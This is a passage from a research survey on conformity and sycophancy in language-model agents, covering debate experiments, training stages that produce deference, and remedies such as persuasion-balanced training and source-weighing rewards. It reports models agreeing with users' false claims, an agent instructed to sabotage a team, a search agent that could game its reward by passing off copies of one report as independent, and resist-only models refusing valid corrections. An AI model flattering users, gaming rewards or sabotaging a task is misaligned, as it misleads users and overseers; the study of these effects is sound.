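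They also told three wrong peers to stress their credentials, use formal logic or appeal to emotion. None of these styles made Qwen2.5 7B less accurate than plain explanations did, and some slightly improved its accuracy. But credentials and logic lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and all three styles lowered it by up to seven points on BBQ questions with passages that lacked the answer. They had no effect when the passage contained the answer.

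Newer models still conform, but at very different rates. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports conformity rates of 64% for GPT-4o mini, 79% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 92% for Llama 3.3 70B in simulated populations of agents. The weakest model conformed least, so general capability is a poor guide to how a model will behave in a group. Conformity also varied with the setting, with rates from 49% to 99% across models on education scenarios and above 84% for every model on social and workplace scenarios.

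### Majority-following in larger groups

A bigger majority is not always more persuasive. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every frontier model tested conformed to some extent, but ten other participants often moved a model no more than five did, and in many cases moved it less. How close the group's answer was to the model's own mattered more. Models readily accepted a group answer close to their own and almost never accepted one far from it. The study warns that someone could exploit this by leading a model away from its answer in a series of small, plausible steps.

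Group size has a different effect when there is no right answer. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) examines groups of agents choosing between two options when no information favours either. It measures a "majority force", or how strongly the group's current majority pulls each agent, which depends on the model's capability and the group's size. Each model has a critical group size beyond which the agents fail to coordinate. In simulations with 50 agents, some of the five models reached full agreement in every run and the others never did. The most capable models could coordinate in larger groups than people typically manage.

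A standard model from statistical physics shows how a small change in this pull can decide between lasting disagreement and near-unanimity. Let m be the share of agents that favour option A minus the share that favour B. Agents reconsider one at a time, and each one chooses A with probability

½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1, and β is the strength of the pull. Suppose A leads by 60% to 40%, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.8, the next agent chooses A with a probability of 58%, which is less than A's current share, so the lead tends to shrink. If β is 2, the probability is 69%, and the lead tends to grow until about 98% of the agents choose A. The dividing line is at β = 1.

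This kind of coordination is useful when agents only need to make the same choice, such as between two equally good file formats. But nothing favoured either option at the start, so agreement among all 50 agents would not be evidence that their choice is better. An orchestrator that sees only the final vote could not tell this case from one in which 50 agents had each found the answer independently.

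### What a debate does to an agent's beliefs

In a debate, each agent has to weigh its own earlier answer against the answers of its peers. *When Identity Skews Debate* describes this with a form of Bayesian updating in which the weight of an answer depends on who gave it. The agent starts with a certain amount of belief in each option. It then adds one weight to the option it chose in the previous round and another weight to the option a peer chose. The probability that it gives a particular answer next is

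(starting belief in that answer + weight added to it) ÷ (all starting belief + all added weight)

Suppose an agent has a belief of 8 in A and 6 in B. It answered A, and its peer answered B. If the agent treats the two answers equally, it adds 3 to each. If it defers to its peer, it might add 1 to its own answer and 5 to the peer's.

| | Chance of keeping A | Chance of adopting B | Adopting minus keeping |
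|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (3 and 3) | 11 ÷ 20 = 55% | 9 ÷ 20 = 45% | −0.10 |
| More weight on the peer (1 and 5) | 9 ÷ 20 = 45% | 11 ÷ 20 = 55% | +0.10 |

The agent had more belief in A, but the extra weight on its peer makes B the more likely answer. The Identity Bias Coefficient measures this distortion. It is the value in the table's last column when labels show the agent who gave each answer, minus the same quantity when the labels are hidden. Here it is 0.10 − (−0.10) = 0.20. This equals the difference between the two weights divided by the total, (5 − 1) ÷ 20, as long as hiding the labels doesn't change the total. The coefficient is positive when the labels make the agent favour its peer and negative when they make it favour itself.

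The researchers measured the coefficient by running debates among five copies of a model, in which each agent saw one peer's answer. The ordinary prompt labeled the agent's own answer "your most recent opinion" and the peer's answer as another agent's. The anonymous prompt listed both as agents' opinions, in random order. "Identity" here means only whether an answer is the agent's own or another's, not a name or rank.

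On medical exam questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19% when the answers were labelled as its own or its peer's. Without the labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. The gap between the two rates fell from 0.608 to 0.024, and the difference of 0.584 is a coefficient that measures how far the labels shifted the model towards its peer. The coefficient was positive in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions involved Mistral 7B, which favoured its own answers on school mathematics.

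Anonymity also reduced harmful flips more than useful ones in most cases. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, it cut the rate at which a wrong peer talked an agent out of a right answer by 64%, and the rate at which a right peer corrected a wrong answer by 15%. Warnings to users' agents and reviewers tended to reduce both kinds of flip much more evenly. These are relative reductions, so the effect on accuracy also depends on how common each kind of flip was to begin with.

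The coefficient rose in the second round of debate for the models tested, so deference may build up as agents respond to answers already shaped by deference. But Qwen2.5-7B had a lower coefficient on every task with four disagreeing peers than with one.

Anonymity could do harm if one agent knows more than the others. The researchers tried to test this by telling one agent to act as a doctor and another as a general assistant. Hiding identities made other agents a third less likely to adopt either one's answers. But both were right on about 80% of the questions when they answered alone, so the "doctor" had no extra expertise for anonymity to hide.

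### Separating conformity from persuasion

An agent that changes its answer during a debate may be conforming to the group, responding to an argument or simply reconsidering. Hao and colleagues separated these possibilities on 1,040 questions about which the five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed. This gave them 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question. Starting from the same first answer, the agent answered again in three separate conditions:

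1. It reconsidered alone, without seeing any peer's answer.
2. It saw its peers' answers but not their reasons.
3. It saw both the answers and the reasons.

If the agent changed its answer when alone, they attributed the change to reconsideration, whatever happened in the other conditions. If it kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's answer given without reasons, they called this strict conformity. If it adopted a peer's answer only when it could read the reasons, they called this reasoning-only adoption, which is the closest of the three to persuasion. The table shows the direction of each kind of change, using the answer from the condition that defines it.

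| Kind of change | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Reasoning-only adoption | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The agent kept its answer in all three conditions in 1,687 of the remaining cases. In 37% of all cases, it changed its answer without any information from its peers, so a study that counted every change during a debate as conformity would greatly overstate how often agents conform. The changes that required an argument were the only kind that did more harm than good, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. These results do not suggest that arguments were especially good at correcting mistakes.

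Some of the cases counted as conformity or persuasion are probably random variation. On another set of questions, GPT-4o gave different answers to identical requests in 22% of paired comparisons, even with no information from peers. An agent that kept its answer when it reconsidered alone might therefore have changed it on a second attempt. Because its peers were copies of the same model, an answer it reached by chance would often match one of theirs. How often agents change their answers when they reconsider alone also depends on the model. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

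Agents were somewhat more willing to adopt a right answer than a wrong one. Hao and colleagues compared agents with similar numbers of peers on their side. When agents saw only their peers' answers, wrong agents with a right peer adopted a right answer 33% of the time, and right agents switched to a wrong answer 24% of the time. When agents also saw their peers' reasons, the rates rose to 40% and 32%. These rates give a discrimination (d') of about 0.26 without reasons and 0.22 with them, while the criterion (c) falls from 0.57 to 0.35, which means agents conceded more readily. The reasons seem to have made agents more likely to change their answers without making them better at telling who was right.

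The number of peers with the right answer made a much larger difference. In a further test, the researchers used the answer key to control how many of four peers were right. GPT-4o's accuracy was 6% when no peer was right, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. In the original debates, about half of the agents that stuck alone to a wrong answer had no peer with the right one.

### Whether debate improves the group's answer

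The discussion is useful only if it improves the group's answer. Hao and colleagues took a majority vote on all 4,900 questions after each condition.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of GPT-4o | 75.1% | 700 |
| Vote of five copies | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Vote after each reconsiders alone | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Vote after seeing answers and reasons | 77.4% | 7,019 |

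The full debate used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone and ended with the same accuracy. Compared with the vote after reconsidering alone, it changed 107 of the group's answers from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong.

On the questions where the agents had disagreed, their average individual accuracy was 42% after reconsidering alone and 46% after a full debate. The result of the vote may not change despite this improvement, because an agent that joins a majority that is already right raises only the average.

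Hao and colleagues also tried to reduce conformity by predicting which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and telling the top fifth to think independently. Among those agents, harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 percentage points and useful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The researchers could predict which agents were about to change their answers, but not whether the change would be a mistake.

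These results come from one round of debate between copies of an old model. Agents with different training might learn more from one another, since they are less likely to make the same mistakes. But a more varied group also has to work out which agents to trust on each question.

### Teams that compromise with their expert

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team of agents makes good use of a member who knows more than the rest. It uses exercises that psychologists developed for human teams. In one, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be to the crew of a crashed spacecraft trying to survive on the moon. NASA supplied the correct ranking, and a team's error is the sum of the distances between its rank for each item and NASA's.

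Each team had four agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini or a mixture of the two. One agent, the expert, received the official reasons for each item's position. The team discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted. In some runs the researchers also told the team which agent was the expert, using a prompt they had tuned to encourage the others to defer. The table shows how much larger the team's error was than the expert's when the expert answered alone.

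| Exercise | Team not told who the expert is | Team told |
|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 79% | 82% |
| Survival at sea | 56% | 59% |
| Choosing a student president | 99% | 74% |

If the expert alone had an error of 20 on the moon exercise, a team that knew who the expert was would have an error of about 36. Identifying the expert made little difference on the two survival exercises, so the main problem was that the agents did not use what the expert knew. According to psychological research cited by Pappu and colleagues, human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

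The discussions suggest that this happens because agents compromise with the expert instead of deferring. In one, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but still proposed putting the heater in eighth place as a compromise. On the moon and student president exercises, teams that compromised more had larger errors, and teams whose members deferred more to the expert had smaller ones. These are correlations, and the pattern was not statistically significant for the exercise at sea.

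Deferring completely to the expert is not always best either. Suppose the expert's estimates are typically off by 1 unit and everyone else's by 3, with no systematic bias. The table shows the typical error of the team's estimate when the individual estimates are combined in different ways.

| Method | Team of four | Team of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the expert alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Equal average, all errors independent | 1.3 | 1.0 |
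| Best weighted average, all errors independent | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Equal average, non-experts all make the same error | 2.3 | 2.6 |

In the team of four, the best weighted average gives the expert 75% of the weight, compared with 25% in an equal average. Larger teams do better if errors are independent, because the non-experts' mistakes partly cancel out, but if the non-experts share a misconception, every new member adds weight to it. Pappu and colleagues found that the gap between team and expert grew as they increased team size from two to four and then eight, as one would expect if copies of the same model share misconceptions.

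The tendency to compromise also protected the teams from sabotage. When one member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the result, the team's performance fell very little. The agents gave a well-informed member and a dishonest one roughly the same limited influence. A team that learned to defer to whoever claimed expertise would use its experts better but be easier to sabotage.

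Teams of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, did better on standard tests. "Told" in the next table means the researchers told the team which member was the best source for each question. The last column shows the score the team could reach if it always picked a member that had the right answer.

| Test | Best single model | Team not told | Team told | Best possible choice of member |
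|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues summarise these results as losses of 6.3% to 41.1% even when teams know who the expert is, but those percentages compare the last column with teams that were not told. On Humanity's Last Exam, telling the team reduces the loss from 41% to 24%. Teams that were told beat the best single model on four of the five tests, although with only 100 questions per test, some of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers chose the expert using the models' results on each question, which no real team would have. Even with this help, the teams scored below the last column on every test, so they sometimes overruled a member who was right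 after being told it was the expert.

### Following an example and following an argument

A peer can influence an agent through its answer alone or through the reasons it gives. Hao and colleagues compared the two by having a single peer support the same wrong answer in four ways. The peer gave only the answer, insisted that the answer was correct, added general text that didn't address the question, or gave a plausible but false argument about the question. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

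| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| The answer and text that doesn't address the problem | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| The answer and a false argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed likely to give up a right answer, so its rates are higher than in an ordinary debate and can't be fairly compared with those of the other two models. The differences within each column are more informative. A false argument about the question did the most harm in all three models. For GPT-4o, the example accounted for most of the effect, and even irrelevant text made it more persuasive. DeepSeek adopted the answer less often when irrelevant text came with it than when the peer simply insisted, which suggests that it detected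 that the text didn't support the answer.

A model may adopt a wrong answer even when no other agent gives it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compares wrong answers from named speakers with text that repeats the wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. A single unattributed statement misled the model 92% of the time, compared with 51% when one named speaker gave the answer. With six statements, the rates were 75% for repeated text and 63% for six different speakers. After switching to a wrong answer, the model gave it an average probability of 92%, so no one could have told from its confidence that it had changed its answer for a poor reason.

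Much of what looks like social pressure in these experiments may therefore be a response to seeing an answer in the context. Hiding the agents' names would not prevent this response. A system could instead show each distinct answer once, along with the checks that support it. If five reviewers say file A is fine but only one ran the program, the coding agent would see one answer and one test result instead of five matching verdicts.

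## How training produces deference and how it can be changed

Hiding names or removing duplicate answers changes what an agent reads but not the model itself. The weight a model gives to a source comes from its training, which usually has several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training then makes it more likely to write the kinds of replies that people or other models rated highly. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems.

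A model could learn to defer at any of these stages. Researchers can narrow down the cause by testing checkpoints, copies of the model saved at the end of each stage.

### Patterns in training text

A model can predict text better if it treats source cues as signs of truth. When a document introduces a figure with "according to the national statistics office", the text that follows usually treats the figure as correct. A model that has learned this pattern may also accept a false figure if somebody puts the same words in front of it.

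Pradhan and Goley suggest a similar explanation for models' trust in impossible statistics. In published work, technical terms often accompany careful analysis, and the numbers beside them are almost always consistent with one another. A model can therefore learn to trust technical language without learning to check the numbers. This explanation is a conjecture that they did not test.

They ran their workplace experiment on four checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model. The table shows differences in the Source Preference Index, which is 0 when a model follows the other sources and 1 when it follows the analyst.

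| Checkpoint | Sound method minus bare figure | Sound method minus unsuitable method | Valid statistics minus impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Preference training | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, version 3.0 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, version 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 already gave much more weight to a figure with a described method, and preference training slightly reduced this effect. Preference training therefore did not create the weakness, at least in this model. Reinforcement learning made the model better at discounting unsuitable methods, but hardly better at discounting impossible statistics.

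The results can't show whether the weakness came from pre-training or fine-tuning, because the earliest checkpoint had been through both. Testing the model before fine-tuning would help separate the two. A more direct test would be to train two small models on texts that differ only in how often citations accompany true claims, then compare how much each model trusts a citation.

### Raters who reward agreement

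The best-known explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer replies that agree with them. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises the main early evidence, a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants across a range of writing tasks. They also found a measurable tendency for human raters to favour replies that matched the user's views over accurate ones.

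Sharma and colleagues also analysed Anthropic's collection of human preference judgements. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. The raters sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic reply to a correct one, as did the preference models, which learn to predict such choices.

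Preference training can turn a slight bias in the ratings into a strong habit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which of two replies a rater would prefer. They then train the language model to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In an idealised version of this process, the odds that the model agrees with a user's false claim become

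new odds = old odds × (share of raters who prefer agreement ÷ share who prefer correction)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model originally agrees with false claims 20% of the time, 55% of raters prefer agreement and β is 0.1. The ratio 55 ÷ 45 is only 1.22, but raised to the tenth power it is 7.4. The model's odds of agreeing rise from 0.25 to 1.86, so it now agrees 65% of the time. If 55% of raters had preferred the correction instead, the same training would have reduced agreement to about 3%.

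*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training can increase sycophancy under certain conditions. It identifies a form of rater bias that predicts when a reward model will favour agreement over correctness. The size of the effect in a real model depends on its raters and training data.

*Semantic Reward Collapse* proposes a possible reason for this bias in the ratings. A rater may mark a reply down because it is wrong or because it is socially uncomfortable, and the reward combines both complaints in one signal. The paper adds this candidate mechanism to the behaviour that Sharma and colleagues observed.

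### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference training doesn't seem to be the main cause of sycophancy in the three open models that Yang (2026) tested in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Yang ran three sycophancy benchmarks on every major checkpoint of each model. After supervised fine-tuning, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training, and at least 85% of its final score. On average, the fine-tuned checkpoints were about as sycophantic as the finished models.

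Yang concludes that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, because models are usually already strongly sycophantic by the end of pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. This finding is stronger evidence about where sycophancy comes from than a proof that preference training could amplify it. But it covers only three open models, and a company whose raters strongly favour agreement might get a different result. Human preferences could also enter during fine-tuning if the example conversations came from a chatbot that had already been through preference training.

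Comparing checkpoints by how often they change their answers can also mislead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages* argues that this rate combines how far a claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a user's objection divides a model's odds in favour of its answer by 4.5. A checkpoint that was 60% sure falls to 25% and changes its answer. A later checkpoint that was 95% sure falls to 81% and keeps it. Training would seem to have made the model less sycophantic, even though the objection reduced both checkpoints' odds by the same factor.

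According to the paper, post-training changes how firmly models hold their answers far more than it changes how much weight they give a claim. Studies that count only how often models change their answers can therefore disagree about which training stage causes sycophancy. Reporting the model's confidence before and after each challenge would separate the two effects.

### Obeying and believing in developers' rules

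Developers also train models to follow written rules about whose instructions count. These rules mostly concern obedience. Learning them might also make a model more likely to believe the people it is told to obey, but this is conjecture.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the company's instruction hierarchy the chain of command. In the October 2025 version of the rules, OpenAI says the model should "obey" user and developer instructions, except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer reply.

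The Model Spec's rules for quoted text and tool output also concern instructions. They treat this material as "untrusted", meaning that it has no authority to instruct the model. The first version, from 2024, assumes that such material contains untrusted data and requires the model to treat any instructions inside it "as information rather than instructions", as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* by the blogger thezvi. By February 2025, untrusted text had become the lowest level of the chain of command, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

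Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say that *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic publishes, plays a crucial role in training its Claude models and directly shapes their behaviour. The company names three "principals" whom Claude should help: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. It also wants Claude to be frank with users, which suggests that being helpful should not mean agreeing with everything they say.

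Anthropic's rules sometimes combine the two kinds of authority. The company may give Claude more specific guidelines, for example on medical advice or tool integrations, and wants Claude to prioritize complying with them. It explains that they often reflect knowledge or context that Claude lacks. Claude therefore has a reason to believe their description of a tool as well as follow their instructions. A fault in the tool that Anthropic did not know about when it wrote the guidelines would still be a reason to doubt the tool's output.

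OpenAI has built a set of 596 prompts to test compliance with 225 parts of its Model Spec. The prompts can include tool messages, and each has a short rubric that explains what compliance would look like. One part requires the model to follow every applicable instruction that does not conflict with a higher authority, but it does not cover factual claims.

One earlier result is evidence against the idea that learning to obey higher-ranked messages simply makes a model believe them more. System messages rank above user messages, yet Kumar and Chopra found that Qwen3.5 followed a wrong "verified source" note less often when it was in the system message than when it was beside the question. The result covers only one model, and the note's distance from the question may explain the difference. A better experiment would test the same model before and after training on the instruction hierarchy,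 using true and false claims in each message role without any instructions. It would measure whether training made the model more likely to believe claims in higher-ranked roles.

### Training models to accept persuasion as well as resist it

Whatever causes deference, developers can try to train it away. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, showed why the training data should include correct challenges as well as mistaken ones. Their method, Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT), generates the examples from conversations between two small models about trivia questions:

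1. Each model answers the question without seeing the other's answer. This makes disagreement more likely, because models often adopt the first answer they see.
2. The models take turns, and at each turn a model writes several alternative replies. When persuading, it tries logic, emotion and claims of credibility. When responding to persuasion, it writes one reply that resists and one that accepts.
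3. Each alternative starts a new branch, so the conversations form a tree. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.
4. Each reply gets one point if its answer is right, plus the points of all the replies that follow it.

In one example, the first model correctly says that Shirley Bassey is the only singer to record three James Bond themes, and the second says Paul McCartney. If the first model holds firm, its reply gets one point for being right and two more because two of the next three replies are right. If it gives in, its reply gets no points, because the answer is wrong and the conversation ends there. The pair of replies becomes an example in which holding firm is better. If the first model had said McCartney and the second Bassey, giving in would be better.

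Counting later replies also lets a reply score well without stating the right answer. For example, "I disagree" can earn points if it leads to a correct answer on the next turn.

The researchers kept only pairs of replies that gave different answers, and balanced the number of examples of resisting and accepting. They first trained each model to imitate the better replies. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO reduces

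loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) ÷ p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) ÷ p₀(worse))])

where p is the probability the model now gives to a reply, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

A model trained only on examples of resisting can reduce this loss by learning to resist everything, regardless of which answer is right. Similarly, a model trained only on examples of accepting can learn to accept everything. With balanced examples, either habit would choose the worse reply about half the time, so the model has to learn when to change its answer.

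The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B. In the last two columns, a speaker argued either against a right answer or for one.

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before → after "Are you sure?" | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 73% → 40% | 55% | 62% |
| Accepting only | 86% | 65% → 56% | 42% | 66% |
| Resisting only | 15% | 44% → 43% | 51% | 14% |
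| Balanced | 23% | 73% → 73% | 80% | 69% |

The model trained only to resist scored well on misinformation but accepted only 14% of valid corrections. The "Are you sure?" challenge barely changed its accuracy, but that accuracy was already low because some training runs produced models that refused to answer. The older models fine-tuned against sycophancy also rejected many valid corrections, accepting less than half of them.

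Balanced training improved the results in the last two columns. If we count every wrong answer after a mistaken challenge as a concession, discrimination (d') rose from about 0.4 to 1.3, while readiness to concede (c) moved only from −0.1 to 0.2. The gain therefore came mainly from the model getting better at telling correct challenges from mistaken ones, an improvement that few of the prompts and interventions in earlier sections achieved.

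Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined how a balanced model decides when to change its answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they could predict 96% of its decisions from the probabilities it gave to its original answer and to the alternative alone. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model seems to have learned to compare the two answers and choose the one it finds more plausible.

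This works well for trivia, because a model can often recognise the right answer even when it fails to produce it. It would help much less with a fact the model never learned, such as the result of a test somebody ran this morning. For such a fact, the model has to judge the source and the evidence, and its sense of which answer is plausible may be misleading.

Balanced training also made the results of teams of models depend less on which model answered first. On common-sense reasoning questions, a team of 8B and 70B models without this training averaged 78.5% after discussion when the 8B model answered first, but 73.2% when the 70B model did. The model that answers first is also the first to respond to the other's answer, so when the 70B model went first, the weaker model had the first chance to persuade it. When the 70B model had balanced training, the averages for the same two orders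 were 77.7% and 78.5%. The training removed the loss from having the 70B model answer first, but did not raise the team's best average.

### Rewarding search agents for weighing sources

A search agent needs to judge documents as well as answers, but developers often train it by rewarding only correct final answers. A correct answer then earns the same reward whether the agent compared independent sources or cited three copies of one press release. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead train a reward model to check how the agent used its sources (*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*).

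The reward model reads the question, the retrieved documents and the answer with its citations. It applies up to six checks in order and stops at the first failure. The table also shows where 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant failed, although all had passed a correctness check. That audit used a slightly earlier version of the last check.

| Check | What the answer must do | Answers that first failed here |
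|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | Cite a relevant document for its main claim | 9.0% |
| 2. Several sources | Cite at least two documents that support the claim | 1.6% |
| 3. Independence | Use support that goes back to at least two separate origins | 33.2% |
| 4. Conflict | Notice any real disagreement among the documents | 12.5% |
| 5. Combination | Avoid overstating agreement, or say which sources disagree | 9.8% |
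| 6. Resolution | If sources conflict, weigh their authority, date and consistency | 0.8% |
| None | Pass every check that applies | 33.2% |

The third check traces each claim to what Zhao and colleagues call its evidence root. Two newspapers share a root if they reprint the same agency report, but not if their reporters interview witnesses separately.

An answer that fails gets the number of the failed check as its label, and one that passes gets 7. For training, the label becomes a reward of

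reward = (label − 1) ÷ 6

so an answer that relies on copies of one source earns 0.33, and one that passes every check earns 1.

Real answers gave the reward model too few examples of handling a conflict. Fewer than one in ten of the 256 audited answers acknowledged a disagreement among their documents, and only five of those passed every check. Zhao and colleagues therefore added documents to real search results and rewrote the answers so that each one failed or passed at a chosen point. They also had to stop the reward model from learning accidental clues. In early data, about 81% of the answers that failed the sixth check used emphatic language, so a model could have learned to penalise confident wording instead of poor judgement. The researchers made the tone neutral to prevent this. A simple rule about dates, length and layout could also identify 90% of the added documents, so they matched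 the format of these documents to the real ones.

Qwen3-4B, a small model, was trained in two steps. It was first trained to imitate a larger model's correct judgements, and then it was rewarded for each correct verdict. On a test set of 1,160 answers, its labelling accuracy rose from 38% to 55% after the first step and 84% after both. The best model without this training, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 87% but wrote more than six times as many tokens per judgement. Shorter judgements matter here because training the search agent takes hundreds of thousands of them.

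Zhao and colleagues then used the reward model to train Qwen3-8B to write better answers from fixed search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played no part in the reward, scored 512 answers before and after training. The average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers scoring at least 5 rose from 19% to 40%.

Much of that gain came from citing sources at all. The share of answers that failed the first check fell from 36% to 4%. Among answers that reached the independence check, the share that passed it rose only from 57% to 65%, and the share that passed every check rose from 9% to 10%. The comparison is rough because these groups contain different answers before and after training, but it suggests that the agent improved more at citing sources than at weighing them.

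An agent could also raise its score dishonestly by presenting copies of one report as independent. If all the documents for a question come from the same original source, an honest answer can't get a label above 3. Zhao and colleagues propose checking these questions separately for labels above 3, because a rise in the overall average can't reveal this problem.

The reward measures how well an answer fits the retrieved documents, not whether it is true, and the researchers do not claim that the agent became more accurate. The second check also penalises an answer that cites only one source, even when that source, such as the text of a law, settles the matter. A developer would need to combine this reward with a check for correctness and probably allow exceptions for decisive evidence.

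### Better judgement or more resistance

The remedies differ in whether they help an agent tell good claims from bad ones or only make it harder to persuade.

| Remedy | Does it improve discrimination, or only lower readiness to concede? |
|---|---|
| Prompt | It mostly lowers readiness to concede. Evidence-gated revision made agents reject correct users too. Pradhan and Goley's checklist helped somewhat with impossible statistics, but often reduced trust in valid ones. |
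| Hidden identity | It can improve discrimination. In debates, it usually reduced harmful flips more than useful ones. In delegation, it reduced missed risks but did little to reduce harm. |
| Internal intervention | There is no clear gain in discrimination. Lee's intervention stopped nearly all flips, useful ones included. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether their altered models still accepted correct sources. |
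| Message filtering | It changes neither in the receiving agent. The system improves only if the filter can tell wrong messages from right ones, and discarding useful messages can lower accuracy. |
| Training only to resist | It lowers readiness to concede and makes the model reject right corrections. |
| Balanced persuasion training | It improved discrimination in Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' tests, mainly on questions where the model could recognise the right answer. |
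| Reward for weighing sources | It improved citation and, to a lesser extent, the use of independent sources. Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether the agent became better at accepting true claims and rejecting false ones. |
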